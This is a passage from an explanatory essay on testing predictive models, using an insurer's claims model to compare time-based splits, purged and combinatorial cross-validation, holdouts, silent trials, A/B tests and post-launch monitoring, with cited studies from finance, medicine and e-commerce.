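So far the insurer's team has used the adjuster's decision as the right answer. Suppose it now wants to predict each claim's final outcome, and claims take up to 18 months to settle. For simplicity, assume that every delay from zero to 18 months is equally likely. At 50,000 claims a year, 75,000 arrived in the last 18 months of the archive, and half of those are still open at the end of 2025. Without these 37,500 claims, 362,500 of the 400,000 have a known outcome.

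### Random splits

In a random split, the team picks a fifth of the claims at random for testing and trains on the rest. Both groups cover all eight years, so the model learns from claims settled in 2025 before it is tested on claims from 2019. The score measures how well the model would do on other claims from the same years. That is useful if the insurer wants to fill in missing entries in old files, but it is weak evidence of how the model will do on next year's claims.

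Random splits can also change which model looks best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) collected eight dated industrial datasets, covering subjects such as loan defaults, delivery times and whether customers accept an insurance quote. They trained four kinds of model on three splits by date and three random splits of the same sizes, with 15 random seeds each. The models generally performed worse on the date splits, and they ranked differently. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the date splits. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that XGBoost had been exploiting information leaked across time in the random splits.

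XGBoost remained a good choice, though. In a wider comparison of 18 methods on the date splits, its average rank was 2.9, second only to a group of neural networks at 2.4. Methods that look up similar training cases had done well on older benchmarks but did poorly on these datasets, perhaps because old cases become less relevant over time.

Most researchers could not have run this check on their usual data. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 11 of 100 commonly used datasets. Another 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to split them by time.

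### One split by date

To split by date, the team chooses a cutoff, such as 1 January 2024, then trains the model on claims that arrived before it and tests the model on claims that arrived afterwards. Of the 300,000 claims that arrived before the cutoff, 37,500 were still open on that day. Nobody knew then how they would end, so the team has to remove them from the training data. In finance this is called purging.

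The purged claims are the slow ones, which are more likely to be large losses or disputes, so the newest training data will contain too many easy claims. The team can avoid this by dropping every claim that arrived in the 18 months before the cutoff, but then its newest training claims date from mid-2022.

The test period has the same problem. Only the 25,000 claims from the first half of 2024 are certain to have settled by the end of 2025. If the team adds the later claims that happen to have settled, it tests the model mostly on ones that settled quickly, which is a form of survivorship bias.

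Teams often set aside a period just before the cutoff to choose between configurations. Using 2023 for this would leave the model without a year of recent training data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of choosing validation cases on Rubachev and colleagues' datasets. Even picking them at random from the whole training period gave better models than setting aside the latest part, partly because training could then run up to the start of the test. Random selection is safe here only because the final test still uses later data.

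A team can hold out whole companies or offices as well as a period of time. *CAME* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help forecast company revenue one quarter ahead. The researchers made every design choice on data from three companies up to the end of the 2023 financial year, then fixed the settings. They tested the system on the next eight quarters and on nine other companies, allowing only documents released before each forecast. The insurer could similarly hold out a regional office to test whether the model works on files from an office whose data was not used to build it.

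The main result in *CAME* covers all 336 company-quarters, including those used to design the system. The release dates also don't limit what the language model learned in training, and the companies tested include Apple and Microsoft, whose revenues are widely reported.

### Walk-forward tests

With a cutoff that moves forward a year at a time, the insurer's walk-forward test looks like this:

| Trained on claims settled by the end of | Training claims | Tested on claims that arrived in |
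|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62,500 | 2020 |
| 2020 | 112,500 | 2021 |
| 2021 | 162,500 | 2022 |
| 2022 | 212,500 | 2023 |
| 2023 | 262,500 | First half of 2024 |

López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, lists two advantages of the test. It simulates what would have happened, so an analyst can compare its results with later simulated trading. It also keeps later data out of training, provided the analyst purges properly.

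He also sees three weaknesses in walk-forward tests. First, they follow only one history, which an analyst can easily overfit. Second, the result depends on the order of events. A share-trading strategy tested from 2007 goes through a crash and then a long rally, and it would behave very differently if the rally came first. Third, the early decisions rest on little data. The insurer's first model has less than a quarter of the training claims of its last, so a poor score for 2020 could mean either that the year was hard to predict or that the model had too little training data. Training every model on the same number of recent claims would remove that difference, but it would ignore older files.

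The test does show how a model performs after a change not covered by its training data, such as the insurer's new leak rule in 2022. A random split would hide the drop in performance, because the training data would include claims from after the change.

*AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) also requires a trading strategy to do well enough in a majority of the test windows, and it rejects any strategy with even one catastrophic window. Only strategies that pass are tested on a final set of unused data. If the insurer's team sets such limits after seeing the scores, it can overfit the limits too.

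When a walk-forward test is repeated with new configurations, luck can again inflate the best result. López de Prado points out that a worthless strategy passes a 5% significance test about once in 20 tries, even if every test is walk-forward.

### Cross-validation with purging and embargo

Cross-validation divides the archive into blocks and tests on each in turn, training on the others. The insurer could use its eight years as blocks. When it tests on 2021, the model trains on claims from both before and after that year.

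Purging matters more here because the test period has training data on both sides. In finance, a model might predict a share's return over the next five days, so the outcomes for Monday and Tuesday have four days in common. If Monday is in the test data and Tuesday in the training data, the model has already been trained on most of Monday's outcome. López de Prado removes every training case whose outcome period overlaps that of a test case. He also excludes training cases from a period just after the test, called an embargo, because conditions then still resemble those during the test. He suggests an embargo of about 1% of the record, which for the insurer is 29 days. No embargo is needed before the test period, since training outcomes that were complete before the test began were already available.

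A test claim from December 2021 can stay open until June 2023, so the rule affects claims long after the test year:

| Claim | Arrived | Settled | Treatment when 2021 is the test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | March 2020 | June 2020 | Training |
| Roof dispute | November 2020 | February 2021 | Purged: still open when 2021 began |
| Car crash | September 2021 | March 2022 | Test |
| Theft | May 2022 | August 2022 | Purged: some test claims were still open |
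| Hail damage | 10 July 2023 | September 2023 | Removed by the embargo |
| Flood | September 2023 | January 2024 | Training |

This leaves about 196,000 training claims, compared with 112,500 for the walk-forward test on the same year. The rule may be stricter than the insurer needs, because two claims open in the same month are usually unrelated, whereas two share returns over the same days partly measure the same price changes. But a court ruling that month could settle both claims, and the team can't easily tell which claims it affected.

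### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) tests on several blocks at once, in every possible combination. López de Prado's example has six blocks, of which two are tested each time. That gives 15 splits, and each block is tested in five of them. Joining the results end to end produces five complete simulated histories, or paths, each with its own Sharpe ratio. In general, with N blocks and *k* tested at a time,

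number of paths = (k / N) × number of splits

Testing the insurer's eight years two at a time gives 28 splits and seven paths. The team gets seven scores for each configuration instead of one, and can see how much they vary. CPCV trains a new model for every split, whereas CSCV reuses stored results. If each run cost as much as Thomson Reuters' final training run, the computing for 28 runs would cost up to $12.6 million.

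More paths can also mean less training data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024), which tested a way of dividing money among investments, split its data into ten blocks and tested models on eight at a time. This gave 36 paths but left only two blocks, about 3.5 years of data, to train each model.

Slow settlement makes this worse for the insurer. Suppose the test years are 2020 and 2023. The other six years contain 300,000 claims, but only about 68,000 remain after purging, the embargo and the exclusion of claims still open at the end of 2025. Nearly all of these arrived before 2020. If the team instead predicted the adjusters' first decisions, and these took a few weeks, it would lose far fewer claims.

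The seven paths are also less informative than seven separate histories would be, because they reuse the same claims, as CSCV's splits do.

### Walk-forward or combinatorial?

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared these protocols on simulated markets. CPCV had a lower probability of backtest overfitting and a better deflated Sharpe ratio than ordinary or purged cross-validation, and walk-forward testing did worst. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites this result but notes that walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation.

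CPCV has an advantage in such a comparison. A walk-forward score comes from one path, and poorly trained models produce the early part of it. The score therefore varies more by chance, and a lucky strategy comes out best more often.

But the researchers wrote the rules of their simulated market. It includes sudden jumps, bubbles and switches between regimes, and because the same kinds of regime can recur, data from after a test period are about as useful and harmless to train on as data from before it. The simulation has no equivalent of a new law, or of a letter from 2023 that explains how a claim from 2021 ended, so it can't show the main problem with training on data from after the test period.

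López de Prado doubts that training on later data inflates scores much. If it did, he argues, backtests run backwards through time would regularly beat those run forwards, and they don't. He gives no figures for this. His argument is also more convincing for prices than for company records, because a claim file or handbook from 2023 often describes what happened in 2021, and a share price doesn't.

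For the insurer, CPCV is good for comparing configurations when answers arrive quickly, because it shows whether one configuration's lead holds up across different years. A walk-forward test is the better guide to next year's score, because the model will also be trained on past data and used on later data. If different configurations score best on the two tests, the most likely explanations are that conditions changed or that the lead was due to chance.

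### Running the whole process on a placebo

Neither method shows whether the team's whole workflow produces good scores when there is nothing to predict. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* proposes running that workflow, including the search for the best configuration, on artificial data that contain nothing to predict. The workflow fails if it still finds significant walk-forward results.

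The insurer could do this by shuffling the final outcomes among claims that arrived in the same week. Suppose 80% of claims end in payment. After the shuffle, a model that always predicts payment is right 80% of the time, and no model can really do better. If the team trains its 60 configurations again and the winner scores 84%, the extra four points come from the process. The team may have picked a configuration that scored well by luck, or some test claims may also be in the training data. The placebo won't reveal a leak such as a reserve that drops to zero when a claim is denied, because the reserve still matches the original outcome, not the shuffled one.

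### A sealed holdout

The simplest protection against selection is a holdout that nobody opens until the team has made all its choices. The insurer could lock away the 25,000 claims from the first half of 2024, choose a configuration by walk-forward tests on earlier years, and score it once on the locked claims. Bailey and colleagues consider holdouts unreliable for investment backtests, where a couple of years of returns provide little evidence. The insurer's holdout should be more reliable, because the standard error on 25,000 independent claims is about 0.2 percentage points if the model is right on 91% of them.

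Someone outside the team should keep the claims, so that the seal is credible. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, also recommend taking a cryptographic fingerprint of each candidate before its test. This is a short code computed from the program and all its settings, and it changes if anyone edits them. An auditor can then check that the version tested is the version registered.

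The 25,000 sealed claims also have to be kept out of the search index and any text used for continued pre-training. They can serve as a test only once, because a second attempt turns them into development data. Leinweber and Sisk's announced test was better protected because it used future prices. The insurer could do the same by testing on claims that haven't arrived yet.

### A reusable holdout

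Using a holdout only once is wasteful, and few teams manage to stop at one use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets a team use a holdout many times. The team submits a configuration without ever seeing the holdout, and the algorithm compares the configuration's score on the team's own data with its score on the holdout.

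Suppose the algorithm allows a gap of about two points. If a configuration scores 92% on the team's claims and 91% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 92%, so the team learns only that the two scores are close. If another scores 96% and 90%, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added, perhaps 90.3%, and deducts one from a fixed budget. (The paper's introduction calls the noisy figure the training score, apparently by mistake.) When the budget runs out, the team can no longer use the holdout.

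This works because a team can only overfit to what it learns about the holdout, and most answers reveal almost nothing. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler version, SparseValidate, based on short answers such as yes or no. Bertran and colleagues' yes-or-no feedback for AI agents limits overfitting for the same reason.

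For a holdout of n records, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted submissions grows no faster than n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can correctly answer more than roughly n² questions from an opponent who knows the true distribution and picks each question after seeing the last answer. These results describe rates of growth, so a holdout of 400 claims doesn't guarantee 160,000 safe answers.

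The guarantee assumes that all cases are independent draws from the same source. If the insurer compared scores on 2022 claims with scores on a 2024 holdout, changing conditions alone could produce a gap of more than two points and use up the budget. It could instead split claims from one period at random between the team and the holdout, and keep claims from a later period sealed. A model's score on its own training claims is also a bad starting point, because it is nearly always too high.

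### A budget for repeated looks

Teams also overfit by watching a result as data come in and stopping when it looks good. Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 histories in which none of 24 trading rules had any skill. An ordinary 5% significance test, run repeatedly as the data accumulated, accepted at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories, while their own protocol, Promote, accepted none.

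Promote treats the test as a series of bets. It gives each rule a stake of 1 and bets a small part of that stake every day that the rule's return after costs will be positive. The stake of a worthless rule doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 480 is at most 1 in 480, however often anyone checks it. Accepting only rules that reach 480 therefore limits the chance of accepting any worthless rule among 24 to at most 24/480, or 5%. A changed rule counts as a new candidate and needs its own share of the same lifetime error budget, and dropping a rule doesn't free up the share it used. When a simulated agent could choose its candidates after seeing past scores, it accepted a worthless one in 1.77% of 3,000 research programmes.

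Promote can take years to detect a profitable rule. When Benhamou and colleagues planted a profit of about 14% a year before costs in one rule, Promote found it in 70% of runs, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. On real prices from 2015 to 2026, it accepted none of the 24 rules.

The insurer would wait less. Suppose experts judge the claims on which a new configuration and the current process disagree, and the configuration's stake rises by 20% when it is right and falls by 20% when it is wrong. With 60 configurations, each stake has to reach 1,200. A configuration that is right in 60% of disagreements should reach that after about 350 disagreements, or roughly a month if it disagrees with the current process on 9% of claims.

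Passing shows that a rule had an advantage at some point in the test, but that advantage may have disappeared since. Benhamou and colleagues recommend a separate check before anyone relies on the rule.

### What each protocol catches

The table assumes that the team uses the first five protocols to compare configurations and then reports the winner's score. The column on later facts covers only what the protocol itself does. Each protocol also needs point-in-time records, a search index limited to the as-of date and a language model whose training cutoff comes before the test claims. Missing cases and wrong labels affect both the training and test data, so no way of dividing the archive can reveal them.

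| Protocol | Luck in selection | Later facts | Missing cases | Wrong labels | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | No | No, and it adds some | No | No | No |
| Single split by date | No | Keeps later outcomes out of training, if purged | No | No | Only those around one cutoff |
| Walk-forward test | No | Keeps later outcomes out of training, if purged | No | No | Those within the test years, once each |
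| Cross-validation with purging and embargo | No | Removes overlapping outcomes only | No | No | Poorly, because it trains on both sides of a change |
| Combinatorial purged cross-validation | Partly, by showing how much scores vary | Removes overlapping outcomes only | No | No | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Sealed holdout, opened once | Yes | Keeps later outcomes out, if it is the newest period | No | No | Only those around one cutoff |
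| Reusable holdout | Yes, within its budget | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen candidates with a testing budget | Yes, including repeated looks | Keeps outcomes from after the freeze out of the design | No | No | No, an old advantage can still pass |
| Placebo run | Yes | Only test cases that are also in the training data | No | No | No |

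## What can only a test on new cases show?

The outcomes of cases in a sealed holdout already exist, so information about them can still reach the model or the team. Suppose instead that the insurer freezes its claims model on 1 March 2027 and runs it on every claim that arrives afterwards. The team can't have chosen a configuration because it scored well on those claims, and no handbook, search index or language model could have contained their outcomes when the model was frozen. If the team tests one frozen model once, neither selection nor look-ahead leakage can raise its score.

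The freeze has to cover the instructions, the settings and the marking scheme as well as the model. A supplier that hosts the model may update it without notice, so the team should ask for a fixed version. The model has to answer when the claim arrives, and the team has to save the answer at once. If a weekly job runs the model on files that adjusters have already worked on for five days, their notes and inspection orders leak into the test again, much as doctors' orders did with the sepsis model.

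A test on new cases doesn't remove every source of error. If the model is scored against the adjusters' decisions, the test still measures how often it agrees with them. If nobody investigates a claim, the team still won't know whether it was fraudulent. A twelve-week trial in spring can't show how the model handles claims from winter storms. A team that keeps testing new versions will also eventually get a lucky pass. If five versions are no better than the current process, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own trial by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

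### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a model runs on new live cases while nobody acts on its output. Most writing about the method comes from hospitals. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial. The developers found changes in the infants' ages, the share of blockages on each side of the body, and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. They needed new data because the first trial's cases had become development data.

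A silent trial adds evidence about the place where the model will be used. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of such local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap in medical AI. The trial also shows whether the inputs arrive on time and in the expected form, which an archive of completed files can't show.

Hospitals don't yet agree on how to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which searched three research databases, found no formal guidelines for them. Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review, reports in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the trials varied hugely in how hospitals ran them and in what they measured. A hospital that reports a successful silent trial may therefore have shown much less than another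 that reports the same.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the insurer's adjusters are right on 80% of claims and it hopes the model is right on 84%. It gives one group of claims to the adjusters and another to the model. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of claims in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

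p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,440. Halving the difference between the accuracies roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

| Model's accuracy, against 80% for adjusters | Claims per group | Time for the insurer to receive both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 3 days |
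| 84% | 1,440 | 3 weeks |
| 82% | 6,030 | 3 months |
| 81% | 24,600 | 1 year |

A silent trial needs fewer claims, because the adjusters and the model can judge the same ones. Suppose the model alone is right on 10% of claims and the adjuster alone on 6%. The claims that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so about 780 claims are enough, instead of 2,880 in two groups. If the insurer only wants to know which is better, experts have to judge only the 125 or so claims on which the two disagree.

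Ruling out rare, serious errors takes far more cases. If a model makes a serious error at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So 300 cases without a serious error are still compatible with a rate of 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at that 5% level takes 30,000 cases without one. One serious error raises the requirement to about 47,000. The insurer receives 30,000 claims in about seven months, but somebody has to check each one for serious errors. At 15 minutes a claim, that is 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work.

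Slow outcomes make these problems worse. The 2,880 claims for the comparison arrive in three weeks, but if the right answer is the final settlement, the last of them may take another 18 months to settle. If the team reads the results six months after the last claim arrives, only about a third will have settled, and those will mostly be the easy ones. The 30,000 claims would take more than two years to arrive and settle.

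The team can use an earlier outcome instead, such as whether the customer disputes the decision within 30 days. *AI as an intervention* recommends this for silent trials in medicine, provided the early measure correlates with the outcome that matters. The team should check that correlation on old claims first.

### Staff who can overrule the model

In the next stage, adjusters see the recommendations and can reject them. The result depends on which ones they reject, so the silent trial can't predict it.

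In the example above, the adjuster and the model are both right on 74% of claims. Only the model is right on another 10%, and only the adjuster on another 6%. If adjusters always follow the model, 84% of decisions are right. If they accept its advice in eight of every ten cases where only the model is right, and reject it in five of every six where only they are right, 87% of decisions are right. If they accept only two of the ten and reject only one of the six, 77% are right, which is worse than the 80% they get working alone. Depending on which advice they accept, the share of right decisions can range from 74% to 90%.

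To find out which pattern it has, the insurer can ask adjusters to record their own decision on a sample of claims before they see the recommendation. The insurer then knows which recommendations changed a decision and whether the change was an improvement. This stage also shows how much time the model saves, including on claims where it changes nothing. It can't show how the same claims would have gone without the model. Adjusters may be doing better this month because the claims are easier or they know somebody is watching.

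### Randomised comparison

A randomised comparison, which technology companies call an A/B test, shows the full effect of using a new model, including side effects that no score on past data measures. The test assigns cases to the new model at random, so the two groups differ on average only in whether they get it.

Speed is one such side effect. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes an experiment in which the travel site Booking.com was deliberately slowed down. A 30% increase in response time reduced conversions (visits that end in a booking) by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model could therefore lose money.

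The insurer could randomise claims, but an adjuster who sees the model's advice on half of them will soon apply what it teaches to the rest. Randomising adjusters avoids this, at a price. Claims handled by the same person tend to have similar results, so each extra claim adds less information. The number needed per group becomes

1,440 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of claims per adjuster and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between adjusters. The insurer has about 50 adjusters, or 25 per group. If ρ is 1%, each adjuster has to handle about 135 claims, which makes 3,400 per group. If ρ is 2%, 25 adjusters per group are too few however many claims they handle. The insurer could then have each adjuster alternate between weeks with the model and weeks without it.

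Another disadvantage of testing two algorithms on separate groups of users is that one may get the easier group by chance. On past data, both can be scored on the same cases, so much of the luck affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that, for this reason, an A/B test can choose the wrong algorithm more often than an offline evaluation does. The paper proposes using offline techniques within the A/B test, so that the two scores share luck again.

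In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials of medical AI and found positive results on the main measure in 70 (81%). That figure probably overstates how often medical AI succeeds, because hospitals tend to run trials of models that already look promising, and failed trials are less likely to be published.

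### Do better offline scores bring better results?

Booking.com compared successful models with proposed replacements, first offline and then in randomised experiments on business measures such as conversions. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that, across 23 classifiers and ranking models, the correlation between the offline gain and the business gain was −0.1.

With 23 comparisons, that figure is imprecise. A true correlation of about 0.25 would also fit the data, but a strong one would not. The Booking.com researchers suggest several reasons for the lack of a strong relation. A model may already have captured nearly all the value available. Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. A model may also improve a stand-in for the real goal without improving the goal itself. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen, which led people to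 click more and book less.

Two good models also rarely disagree. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that is 80% accurate and a replacement that corrects half its errors but makes new ones on 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models differ on only 15% of cases, so the other 85% add noise to the experiment without adding information. Booking.com therefore restricts such experiments to users for whom the models disagree.

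Offline tests worked much better at Amazon. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results. They mixed each pair's results into a single list for real shoppers and counted which model's products sold more units. Then they scored the same models offline on about two million recent searches, using 36 measures. The best measures matched the sales result in 97% of the 101 pairs with a clear winner, and in 94% of all 114. Choosing the best of 36 measures inflates these figures a little through luck, but many of the measures scored about the same.

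Measures that counted actual purchases did well, while those based on an estimated probability of purchase picked the right winner in only 62% to 78% of pairs. The choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast with Booking.com, whose offline scores often measured something other than bookings. Wang and colleagues also predicted only which model was better, which is easier than predicting by how much. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) reports a similar result from another search engine, but for only one model. Engineers chose the model offline, and a two-week A/B test confirmed the improvement.

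An insurer that scores its model offline against the final cost of claims is in a position like Amazon's. If it instead scores the model on agreement with adjusters and hopes for fewer disputes, its position is closer to Booking.com's.

### Live tests of trading agents

Researchers can compare the same trading methods on old and new data. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2024 prices to choose settings for 32 AI methods, then backtested the methods on 2025 prices. They ran 14 of the best in a simulated account on a real exchange from June to September 2026, then backtested those 14 on the same months.

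| Median return | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Simulated account, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning methods | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods, mostly language models | about −30% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The two columns for 2026 are fairly close, so most of the change came from the new period rather than the handling of orders. Luck in selection could explain part of the first group's fall, since the researchers had picked those eight for their 2025 results, but it can't explain the second group's rise, which suggests that the market had changed in that group's favour.

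The researchers then traded four of the methods with real money for four weeks. Bitcoin rose 11.6%, more than any of the four earned. Only the method based on the language model Qwen made a profit. It earned 3.7%, compared with 10.1% in its simulated account over the same weeks. The gap between the intended price and the actual one was about six times larger with real money than in simulation. Over four weeks, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.6, so the live results are better evidence about the cost of real trading than about any method's skill.

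*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 trading days in 2025, with simulated money. All 21 made a profit on US stocks, but 17 lost money on a prediction market, where people bet on events. A model's Sharpe ratio in one market was almost unrelated to its ratio in the other. The stock-market ratios ran from 0.6 to 2.6, with a standard error of about 2.2 each, although the models held many of the same shares, so chance affected their results in similar ways.

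Other live results are more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents traded profitably in real time and often beat buying and holding, though none did best on every asset. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) criticises all live tests because nobody can repeat the same weeks and a language model may trade differently each time it runs. Running several copies at once would measure the model's randomness, but only under one set of market conditions.

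Backtests of these agents are often not much better. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems and found that 50 reported a split by time and 47 reported trading costs.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring the model after a trial ends covers seasons and storms that the trial missed, and gradually collects the tens of thousands of cases needed to detect rare errors.

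Booking.com often has to wait months for the right answer, such as whether a guest will write a review. In the meantime, its teams look at the distribution of a model's scores. A model that separates two kinds of customer well usually gives many low scores, many high ones and few in between, so a single hump in the middle is a warning sign. Teams can do this check before they know the outcomes, but it doesn't show whether a confident model is correct.

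*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes two further lessons from the company. One of its models recommended departure airports and had proved its value in tests. When a data source failed, the model began suggesting the most popular airport to everyone, and responsibility for it was split between three teams. The company also compared older models with simple alternatives. In most cases the alternative did no worse, although the models had beaten such alternatives when they were new. The insurer could likewise run a simple rule alongside its model, without acting on the rule's output, and investigate if the model's lead disappears.

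Published evidence on this stage is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Bank supervision as a permanent test

Banks have run tests of this kind since the 1990s. Under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, a bank that uses its own model for trading risk makes a daily forecast of the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count how many times the bank's losses exceed the forecast over 250 trading days. Although they call this backtesting, it is a test on new cases because the bank makes each forecast before the loss occurs.

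A correct model should have 2.5 breaches on average. Up to four breaches put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. From the fifth onward, each breach raises the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

The zones are a compromise because 250 days is a small sample. A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year, while a model whose breaches are twice as frequent as they should be has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Lowering the limit would flag more bad models but also more good ones. An insurer that audited 250 claims a year for serious errors would face the same trade-off, without learning each result the next day as a bank does.

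US guidance on bank models in general has recently become looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces the 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The new guidance still calls for banks to validate a model, generally before first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. It also calls for review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to have an effect. But it is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it.

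The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a regression model that a bank fits to its old loans, but not a language model fine-tuned on the same loan files. Under the guidance, banks decide which controls to use for the excluded tools through their own risk management.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out five principles for model risk in a statement that took effect in May 2024. One of them is independent validation.

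### Objections and replies

Randomised trials are expensive, and silent trials also need experts to label cases. Testing in stages limits the cost, because a model that fails a silent trial on a few hundred claims never reaches the more expensive stages. A model that only sorts incoming mail may not need a randomised trial.

Delay also leads to about 170 more wrong decisions a month if the insurer's model really is four points better than its adjusters. Launching the model at once causes as many extra errors if it is four points worse, and the insurer might not notice them without a comparison. A trial justifies the delay when the team is unsure whether the model is better or worse, and after a backtest the team usually should be unsure.

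Some people consider it unethical to assign customers to a better or worse service at random. If nobody knows which service is better, random assignment is at least as fair as any other method, and the team can agree in advance to stop early if one group is clearly suffering. Silent trials avoid most of the problem. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service hid the software's output from clinicians, so it could not influence any patient's care. Governance teams were able to approve the study as a service evaluation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review. A silent model may still detect a dangerous illness that doctors have missed, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand whether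 someone will check its most serious alerts. If staff act on an alert, the trial is no longer silent for that patient.

The hardest objection to answer is that suppliers replace their models every few months, while the insurer's comparison of final settlements takes about 19 months, so the result describes a model that is no longer sold. Measuring outcomes that are known sooner helps, and so does running each new version silently beside the current one, which takes hundreds of claims instead of thousands. The insurer can also keep a permanent control group by letting adjusters decide a random 5% of claims without the model. This would provide 2,500 claims a year, enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 points between working with and without the model. The result would apply to the insurer's practice of using and updating models, not to any single version.
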